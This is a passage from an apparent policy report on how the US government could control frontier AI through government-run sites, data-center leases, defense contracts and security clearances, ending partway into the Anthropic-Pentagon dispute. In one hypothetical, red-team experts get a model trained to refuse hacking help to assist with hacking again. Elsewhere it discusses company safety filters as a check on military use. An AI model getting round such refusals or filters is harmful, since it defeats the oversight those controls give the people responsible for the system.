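| Staffing | Clears staff, approves the director and can demand a removal | Hires, pays and manages the staff |

Compared with an ordinary sale, the company would lose the most control over how the model could be used. Its usage policy would no longer bind government users, because the government would own the model. If the company objected to some military use, it would have to negotiate an exclusion into the original contract or leave when the term ended. It would keep more influence over training, since officials would often have to rely on its judgment of what a proposed training run was likely to produce.

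### A disputed release

Imagine the site finishes a model that is much better than its predecessor at chemistry and at finding flaws in software. The company wants to train a version to refuse to help with hacking, then sell it to drug makers. The military's cyber units want to keep the model secret so they can use the flaws it finds before anyone repairs them.

The laboratory director submits a proposal for release with the company's test results. As in the annual stockpile assessment, the department asks experts from another laboratory to challenge the results. After three weeks, the experts get the commercial version to help with hacking again. The company replies that few customers are as skilled as the experts, and that it could detect and block those who are because they would reach the model only through its servers. The department still refuses the release.

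The company has little recourse. It can't sue for breach, because the contract gives the decision to the department, and it can't take the weights elsewhere. It could train a weaker chemistry model on its own machines or let the contract expire. If Congress gave the director the same protection as the weapons laboratory directors, he or she could state the disagreement in a report that no official may edit. The report would make the department explain its decision, but it wouldn't move the model.

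The department could also get its way by delaying. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier AI company, estimates that a model the government obtains would fall behind the frontier within a quarter. A six-month review could therefore destroy most of a release's commercial value, even if the department eventually approved it. The contract would need a deadline and a rule for what happens when the department misses it. If the model then goes on sale automatically, an overloaded office may let something dangerous through, but if the model stays on the site until the review is finished, officials have little reason to hurry.

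Choosing how to pay the contractor is also difficult. A company that receives a share of commercial sales has a reason to make its test results look reassuring. One that earns only a fee has less to lose by reporting bad news, but also less reason to develop products that civilians want. Los Alamos largely avoids this problem because warheads have no commercial market.

Gladstone heard privately from dozens of people in government and the AI companies that company policy teams screened what officials learned. It proposes having the overseers talk directly and constantly to the researchers, and protecting whistleblowers. Direct contact would help the department judge the hacking risk, but the government would still have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging the release of a model that it wanted, as a customer, to keep to itself. An independent board could decide such cases, though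 the cyber units would probably resist giving it the information it needed.

### Where the analogy is weak

Theft of model weights is harder to detect than theft of a warhead, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, where an inventory would still find them. But the nuclear laboratories have always had to protect information too, and Wen Ho Lee's copying of weapons codes showed that this protection could fail badly. The risk of copying can also be a reason to choose a government site. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to protect weights from determined states without government help. This argument is strongest for a model that stays in one place and much weaker for one that runs in many data centers to serve millions of customers.

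Secrecy would also delay rivals less than it did with the atomic bomb, because a rival that can't steal a model may be able to train its own. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the AI office at Los Alamos, told Vox that only a handful of people understood nuclear energy in its early days, whereas much AI work now happens in the open.

The same model can serve a hospital, a bank and a military planner, so a site built for secret work would shut out most of the model's potential users. The design partly addresses this by keeping the strongest models inside and selling customers weaker ones, and the department could raise the limit on what is sold as competitors caught up. However, jhallard argues that customers' use of a model generates data for training the next one, and a closed site would lose much of that. The laboratories have their own data, and according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective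 on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, their simulations produce measurements that have never existed before. Such data should help a model more with physics than with everyday office work.

Congress pays for Los Alamos, while private investors pay for most frontier AI. jhallard reports that AI companies' commitments to buy computing power can reach tens of billions of dollars. But the state could control a site without buying every machine in it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is leasing the Lux system in partnership with the chip company AMD, and one of the laboratory's directors told GovCIO Media & Research that the laboratory operates it and provides the power, space and cooling. The state might also share security costs, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends for measures that mainly protect the nation. Leasing would attract investors who are content with a steady rent, but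 those hoping to own part of the next dominant company would have less reason to invest.

When the operator of Los Alamos changes, most of the staff stay, partly because few other places employ warhead designers. AI researchers can move to a competitor, and many hold shares that could lose value under state control. In jhallard's scenario of government coercion, senior safety researchers leave first on principle, and people who joined for the money follow once the shares fall. Those who remain work fewer late nights, which a contract cannot prevent. A contractor could offer high salaries to make up for the shares, but many leading researchers are already rich and care more about the mission. A company that agreed to the arrangement would probably lose fewer people than one forced into it.

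The strongest reply is in jhallard's own essay. AI is taking over more of the research, so a company that now depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers might eventually depend on 15 executives, and governments have long managed contractors' executives. This gives the state a reason to wait, though nobody knows when, or whether, the leading researchers will become replaceable.

Much of the knowledge needed to build a frontier model is also held by teams and has never been written down. Meta recruited leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with enormous pay packages, but by early 2026 it had not regained a place among the top American developers, according to jhallard. A new operator might inherit the weights and the code and still be unable to make the next model. But Los Alamos also began with people and knowledge from outside the government, and it built up a permanent workforce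 over decades. The subsidiary in the design could do the same if its employees and records passed to each new operator, though the government could hardly dismiss the company during the first contract.

The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Schneier and Sanders note that OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Buying either company could therefore be extremely expensive. The government could avoid most of that cost by not taking existing models. Instead, it could pay for new training runs at its own site, own the results from the start and buy a license to the methods it needed.

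The company would still have to agree. Triad's fee is tiny compared with the Los Alamos budget, and a successful AI company would have little reason to give up its best models for a similar fee. It might accept if its business were failing, which is the case Schneier and Sanders have in mind. It might also accept if the government banned it from training such models anywhere else, but then it could argue in court that the ban was itself a taking.

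## Government-backed computing sites

The US government helps private developers build the data centers where companies train most frontier models, but it doesn't own them. Most of its help goes to the land and power plants around the computers, which limits what the government can ask for in return. Developers measure a data center by the electric power it can draw, and a gigawatt (GW) is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

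### What the government offers

Permits cost the government less than its other contributions. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for large data centers, generally those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. For environmental reviews under the order, federal aid that covers less than half of a project's cost is presumed not to amount to substantial federal control.

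Federal loans have gone mainly to electricity companies. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* lists a $26.5 billion package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, meant to add more than 16 GW to the grid. It also lists a $1.52 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant in Michigan and a $1 billion loan to restart one in Pennsylvania. Microsoft benefits from the Pennsylvania loan because it has agreed to buy the plant's power for 20 years, but the borrower is its supplier, so the government has no loan contract with Microsoft that it could use to influence an AI model.

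AI developers have had less success with guarantees. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

Tax relief gives the government even less to bargain with. Since 2025, federal law has let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the first year. Any company that meets the conditions gets the deduction, so officials can't withhold it from a developer whose plans they dislike.

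In return, the government mostly asks for things that have little to do with AI. Under Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, technology companies promise to supply or buy their own electricity, pay for the grid upgrades they need and create local jobs.

### Stargate

Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025. OpenAI, the software company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX said the venture would spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. SoftBank took charge of finances and OpenAI of operations. Trump promised to help with electricity, by declaring an emergency if necessary, but announced no federal money. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, is on private land.

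The announcement therefore gave the government no new legal claim on Stargate. Trump's support may have helped the partners raise money and get permits, and they have reason to want to keep it. This gives the government political influence, but OpenAI would have to take that influence into account even without the White House announcement.

### Data centers on federal land

The Department of Energy can offer developers public property, including Cold War uranium plants that still have strong grid connections. In April 2025 it identified 16 possible sites, and that July it chose four to offer: Paducah, Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*). It has since added Portsmouth, in Ohio, which became the largest project.

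| Site | Developer | Planned size | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | 10 GW | Groundbreaking in March 2026; lease still incomplete in August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, an investment firm | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen; lease still incomplete in August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, an engineering contractor | 1 GW | Lease negotiations announced in July 2026 |
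| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Undecided | Department turned down the proposals for now |

Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reported that the department was seeking proposals at Idaho in the fall of 2025.

Private investors are paying for nearly all of this. The Paducah campus and its power plants alone would cost more than $100 billion and be finished in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the campus's power agreement. At Savannah River, NNSA (2026) expects about 2 GW of on-site generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear power. It has chosen Amentum for negotiations but warns that this is not a final award.

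The Department of Energy (2026) said in March that it was leasing land at its Portsmouth site in Ohio to an affiliate of SB Energy. The company agreed to pay for a faster cleanup of the old uranium plant and for $4.2 billion of power lines. During emergencies, the campus will use less electricity or supply backup power to the grid. On AI, the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) mentions only that the data center "could have dedicated support" for research in fields such as fusion and national security, which is much weaker than a right to a fixed share of the machines.

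OpenAI will be the main tenant. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reported that it would take about 8 GW under a 20-year lease, with the first 800 MW ready in 2028. SB Energy will build, own and operate the buildings. The chip maker Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and backing the first 4.25 GW with a guarantee, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. Nvidia, a supplier, has taken on the risk that Friar had suggested the government might share.

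The first buildings may not be on federal land. Forster found that SB Energy's permit applications covered just over 1,000 acres of private land around the plant, and that the company had options to buy this land. If SB Energy builds there first, OpenAI could be training models in Ohio before the department has a tenant.

Pike County's term sheet of November 18 would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years (Pike County, 2026). In place of the tax, the company would make payments worth $1.5 billion if it built all 17 planned buildings. The county commissioners approved the terms that day, but *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reported that the terms were non-binding and that no money would change hands until the two sides signed a definitive agreement.

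The US government has a stronger formal position in the gas plant meant to power the campus. Japan promised $33.3 billion for the plant as part of a $550 billion investment pledge. Under the two governments' September 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding*, the US president selects the investments. Japan may refuse to fund one, but the president may then raise tariffs on Japanese exports. The United States or its designee runs the company that holds each investment. The two governments split the cash equally until each has received an amount based on Japan's investment plus interest, after which the United States gets 90 percent.

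The memorandum isn't legally binding, however, and Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant* reported that SB Energy, a private company, would operate the plant. The government would control an investment in the power supply.

### Supercomputers and the Genesis Mission

The department has more control over machines inside its own laboratories. In October 2025 it announced two supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox, with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Solstice would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000. The same month it announced Lux and a later machine, Discovery, at Oak Ridge, in a partnership with AMD worth about $1 billion in public and private money.

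A department official told Reuters that the companies in the AMD deal would supply the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. The announcements did not say how the two sides would divide it. The split determines how much public research the government gets in return for its space and electricity. Whatever the split, a laboratory that operates a machine can cut off a user within minutes, though it may then have to answer for a breach of contract.

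These machines are part of the Genesis Mission, the federal program for scientific AI. In December 2025, 24 organizations signed memorandums with the Department of Energy. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among them. Some signatories already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only expressed interest. At least one, the start-up Radical AI, negotiated its own wording, according to FedScoop.

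A year later, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reported 297 research projects at 369 institutions. Lux, the program's first AI supercomputer, was in service, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion in tools and computing. In October, Wilkinson reported $2.4 billion in pledges, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI.

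In the Genesis Mission, the companies are subsidizing the state. The credits probably cost them less than face value, and scientists who build their work around one company's model may find it hard to switch when the credits run out. Federal money is less certain. Agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Darío Gil, who directs the program, told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding." A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in fiscal year 2027.

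### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, while Trump was visiting the United Arab Emirates, the two governments announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus, and American companies are to run most of the computing. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and the partners planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. The UAE agreed to fund data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, in return for access to American chips.

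The US government controls the supply of chips through export licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A full gigawatt would require several hundred thousand of these chips, so the campus can't reach its planned size unless the US government keeps approving shipments. The government can refuse a new shipment within a day, but a refusal doesn't affect chips that are already running.

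The UAE controls the campus's land and electricity. It could shut the campus down within hours, or send police to seize the machines and any model weights stored on them. It would then have trouble getting replacement chips or the next generation of models.

The American operators have the most direct control over remote access because they can close a customer's account. The US government can pressure them at home, and its June order to Anthropic showed that it was willing to restrict who may use a model. Either government could therefore stop most of the work in Abu Dhabi, though the UAE could stop it faster and the United States could stop it for longer.

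### Does funding or hosting give control?

A government can be a landlord, a lender, a large customer or a licensor of chips, and each role lets it stop something different. The times below are rough estimates that assume ordinary contract terms.

| Position | What it can stop | How fast | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Construction before the lease; occupation after a serious breach | At once before signing; months or years afterwards | Models that the tenant has copied to another site |
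| Lender | Payments it has not yet made | Days or weeks | A project that has already drawn the money or can refinance |
| Anchor customer | Its own purchases | Days to months | Work for everyone else |
| Licensor of chips | Future shipments abroad | A day | Installed chips, and most sales inside the United States |

None of these positions gives the government a say over what a company trains or releases, unless the government writes one into the agreement. In Grossman and Hart's terms, a landlord gives up most of its residual rights for the length of the lease. If OpenAI finds an unforeseen use for its computers in Ohio, neither the department nor SB Energy is likely to have grounds to object.

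An anchor customer's power depends on its share of the business. At Portsmouth the anchor is OpenAI, and SB Energy would have trouble finding customers for 8 GW without it. A government that used a small part of the campus would have little leverage from threatening to leave.

Cutting off electricity is a faster means of control than any of the four in the table. The department already has emergency powers over the grid, and during a winter storm in early 2026 it used them to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers. Officials could in theory use similar powers to cut power to a site where they feared a dangerous training run. But Congress wrote these powers for blackouts, so a company would probably sue. It could also move the work to another data center, perhaps before a court ruled. Owning the power plant would give the state firmer control. In November 2025, according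 to Bloomberg Law's *US to Own Nuclear Reactors Paid for by Japan Investment Fund* (2025), the government planned to buy and own up to ten large reactors, though none had been built yet.

### Junior partner or gatekeeper

The government spends far less on computing than the companies do. Company plans that Fortune reported in October 2026 would bring the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to as much as $740 billion this year. The Senate's draft funding for Genesis equals about 0.06 percent of that. The federal power loans listed above, about $29 billion in all, equal about 4 percent, and the borrowers must pay them back. The comparison is loose because the companies' total includes warehouses and foreign sites, but no plausible correction would make the government a major investor.

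The opposite reading is that companies need the government's land, because they have plenty of money but are short of places with enough power where somebody will let them build. The administration is using federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition, according to the news report summarized in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy invited proposals in October 2025 and then turned them down, which left the developers little choice but to look elsewhere. The department's spokesman gave no reason beyond a focus on other sites, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

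But states and counties issue many of the scarce permits. Kentucky's regulator can delay the Paducah project, and Ohio's environmental agency decides whether SB Energy may fill streams and wetlands. The two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year bans on data centers, although these don't apply within the city. SB Energy also has options on private land, which weakens the department's bargaining position as landlord because the company could build there instead.

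Bargaining power also shifts over time. Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a foreign mining company has its best bargaining position before it invests. Once it has spent its money on a mine it can't move, the host government can demand better terms. Brookfield would be in a similar position at Paducah after building the data centers, although American courts would protect its lease better than many mining companies could expect abroad. A developer would also keep some leverage because chips go out of date within a few years. It has to keep reinvesting, and could let a site run down if the government demanded too much.

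Under the published terms, the government controls where and when some data centers are built but has little say in what happens inside them. It has used its bargaining power mainly to get cleanup, power lines and protection for electricity customers. It could have asked for reserved computing time or the right to inspect security, and it can still do so where leases are unsigned.

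## Defense contracts and security clearances for AI companies

Defense contracts directly address how the government may use a company's models, which leases and power loans leave open. Classified contracts also require security clearances, which determine who in the company may learn what the military does with its models.

### The 2025 prototype agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would develop AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for military work. OpenAI's award was an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract that is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The two sides can negotiate nearly all of its terms, and a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition.

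A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend, and the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. Spread over two years, the full $200 million would come to $100 million a year. Going by company statements and press reports from the time, that was about 1 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue of $10 billion, 2 percent of Anthropic's $5 billion and 0.03 percent of the $350 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2024. It was a large sum only for xAI, which had revenue of roughly $430 million a year. The other three companies could easily have done without the money, so the prospect of bigger contracts later and the risk of angering the government probably influenced them more.

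The companies also gained some influence over the Pentagon. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. Under all four agreements, the Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and plans. The companies would comment on its AI strategy, run exercises with its staff and forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The Pentagon may have few alternatives, since the developers know the most about what their next models will do.

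### Moving onto classified networks

Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with the software contractor Palantir, according to Tom's Hardware. In a January 2026 memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

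Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reported that the same memo requires suppliers to be able to give the military their latest models within 30 days of public release, and that this would be a primary criterion in future purchases. A company that sold a new model to the public but withheld it from the military for longer would therefore be at a disadvantage.

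Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon turned to the company's competitors. xAI reached a classified deal in February, OpenAI on February 27 and Google in late April. On May 1 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying. According to the Miami Herald, an official told reporters that some of the companies had active contracts and others had not yet signed a formal one.

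At the end of August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). As of September 11, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

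The department said that having several suppliers would help it avoid "vendor lock," or dependence on one company. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon appeared to be using its deals with other companies to press Anthropic to give up its limits.

### Who judges what is lawful

When a contract allows "all lawful purposes" instead of binding the military to a company's usage policy, government lawyers are the first to judge whether a use is allowed. A company that disagrees can go to court, but only if it learns about the use.

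The law sets few limits in the areas that worry AI companies most. Warren pointed out that no statute bans lethal autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. The limits also depend on which body of law applies. Generally, Title 10 of the US Code governs military operations, and Title 50 governs intelligence gathering and covert action, much of which is secret (Fortune, 2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency works under both.

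The best argument for the standard is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who sets bad limits on the armed forces, but they can't remove a company's executives. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Khlaaf objected to private corporations making decisions in war that are the state's responsibility, including decisions about guardrails. But democratic control requires that Congress know what the government has agreed to. Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details, and asked for the full text of all eight agreements.

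### OpenAI's terms compared with Google's and xAI's

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes," but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Critics attacked the terms over surveillance, and on March 2 the company announced an added ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. The National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy."

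The weapons clause relies on rules that the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes can't loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the autonomous weapons directive by its 2023 date, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. This could soon matter because, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the president ordered the Pentagon in a June memorandum, NSPM-11, to update the directive within 90 days.

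Google's terms are known mainly from a report in The Information, which other outlets summarized. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* gives some of the wording, and PYMNTS quotes Google's statement about how it provides access. Even less is public about xAI's terms, though Fortune (2026) reported that xAI had agreed to terms similar to Google's.

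| Issue | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Reportedly similar |
| Domestic surveillance | Bans intentional surveillance of Americans | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
| Autonomous weapons | Bars independent direction where existing rules require human control | "Should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
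| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not public |
| Hosting | Cloud only, with filters that OpenAI runs | Remote access, including on Google's machines | Not public |
| Company's recourse | Can terminate if the government breaks the terms | No veto over lawful operations | Not public |

Control of the filters may be the most important difference. A company that runs its own filters can block a use in practice even if its contract gives it no veto. Google has agreed to change its filters on request, and Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage," according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). OpenAI's position is less secure than it looks, because if its filters blocked a lawful use, the Pentagon could argue that the company was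 breaking its promise to allow all lawful purposes. The published clauses don't settle who would win that dispute.

Google can still turn down particular projects. Tom's Hardware reported that it left a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

Accounts also differ on how often OpenAI's military models may refuse a request. A document that the Pentagon released to The Intercept described models for national security with "minimal refusal rates." A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when the company objected. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appeared in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept, which is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked only for final documents, and none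 of those it received were marked as drafts. The government blacked out the matching passage in the February 27 contract, so outsiders can't check either account.

### What a company can see and stop

Because OpenAI serves these models from a cloud, it can update them, change their filters or withdraw them, which it couldn't do remotely with the model it installed at Los Alamos. OpenAI also expects its filters and cleared staff to show whether anyone crosses its red lines. According to The Intercept, the February contract lets company engineers work alongside military commands. The government redacted the contract's entire section on "System Oversight." It had not yet released Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks, so it was unclear whether they had a similar section.

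Even a company with models in classified use may know little about particular operations. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he didn't know. Hundreds of Google employees urged their company to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, but Google signed a deal for it anyway.

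The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data about companies' proprietary systems to monitor them properly. Each side depends on the other for information, because the company knows more about the model and the military knows more about how the model is being used.

Either side can also end the relationship. OpenAI may end its contract if the government breaks the terms, though the Pentagon could switch to another supplier. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. It also bans unauthorized or unlawful AI surveillance of US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

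### How clearances work

A company can get a facility clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for a contract that requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's ownership, directors and foreign ties. The company signs a security agreement and appoints a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. These two officials need personal clearances at the company's level, as do the most senior manager and usually the chair of the board. The board can formally exclude its other members from classified information instead of having them cleared.

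The company must report any foreign holding of 5 percent or more of its shares, along with foreign directors and significant foreign debts or income. These ties do not automatically disqualify it. If they pose a risk, the remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has.

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| Owns shares but can't appoint a director | The board passes a resolution shutting the investor out of classified information |
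| Can appoint a director but doesn't control the company | A security control agreement adds a government-approved outside director and a security committee |
| Controls the company | A special security agreement requires outside directors to outnumber the investor's representatives, and limits access to the most sensitive information |
| Controls the company, which needs broader access | The investor gives most voting rights to cleared US citizens through a proxy agreement or voting trust |

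SoftBank owned about 11 percent of OpenAI by the end of 2025, well above the reporting threshold but far short of control. A company can also do its classified work in a subsidiary and formally exclude the parent from that work. OpenAI received its 2025 award through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector.

Employees need their own clearances. The employer nominates a US citizen whose job requires access, and the employee fills in a long questionnaire on past addresses, jobs, finances, relatives and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers and may interview people who know the applicant. Officials then weigh the findings against 13 guidelines, including one on foreign influence. If they approve, the employee signs a nondisclosure agreement and may see only what the job requires. The process can take many months, and automated checks continue afterwards. Noncitizens can get limited access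 in rare cases.

The government has wide discretion over who gets a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely question the merits of a refusal.

### How clearances change a company

Suppose a cleared OpenAI engineer sees the military use a model in a way that seems to break the contract. She can't describe it to an uncleared colleague, even the one who wrote the company's rules on weapons, and she can tell a cleared manager only if he needs to know. Directors excluded from classified information can oversee the contract's price and general risks, but must rely on cleared colleagues to learn whether the military is keeping its promises. OpenAI's use of its right to terminate therefore depends on a small group that people can join only with the government's approval.

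The citizenship rule also excludes much of the workforce. The think tank MacroPolo found in 2022 that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had come from China, slightly more than had come from the United States. Some have since become US citizens, and the others can still work on unclassified models. But if the government classified the training methods or weights of frontier models, noncitizens would largely lose access to core research. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel 2026) favors vetting based on individual risk, so that companies can keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad. Exclusion can also backfire. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen lost his clearance in 1950, and after the United States deported him in 1955, he led China's missile program.

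In June 2025 the Army commissioned four current and former technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it part-time. They were OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil; its former research chief, Bob McGrew; and the technology chiefs of Meta and Palantir. Three days later the Pentagon published OpenAI's $200 million award. The Army promised to keep the officers away from decisions that could benefit their companies, and there is no public evidence that the commissions affected the award. The Army can give these officers orders while they are on duty, but the commissions give it no authority over their employers.

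### Proposals to secure the companies

Some writers want the government to protect AI companies whether or not they do classified work. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) compared the leading developers to private nuclear facilities and argued that disclosure rules were far too weak to stop Chinese spying and sabotage. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 30, 2026), addressed to the White House, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and no longer as a private business decision.

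Proposals differ in how much they would require of companies. IAPS's *After Mythos* suggests that the National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and data centers, which could volunteer for help in detecting threats. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing government-defined hazard levels and independent examiners inside the companies, and notes that the Pentagon already stations inspectors in weapons factories. RAND studied seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care and warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.

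Security rules would also give the government more power over staff and research. If everyone who works on a frontier model needed a clearance, officials could remove a researcher and the company would have little chance to object. They could also slow a line of research by delaying clearances for the people it needed. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war and later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. Krebs resigned a week later, although fewer than ten of the company's employees held clearances. A suspension would do far more damage to a frontier developer whose entire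 research staff needed clearances.

The risk of abuse justifies designing the rules carefully, but model weights still need protection because theft would also take control away from the company. Voluntary threat warnings and stronger protection for data centers would transfer little power to the government. Mandatory clearances would transfer much more, but Congress could reduce the risk by requiring them only for the few people who can copy the weights and by letting an independent panel hear appeals.

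## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. It got the clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude AI models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a separate version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than those for commercial customers. By January 2026 the rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision.

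These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. The Pentagon therefore had effective control over the copies it was running. The dispute was about what the Pentagon had to promise to get those copies and their successors.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable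 enough to run lethal weapons on its own. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

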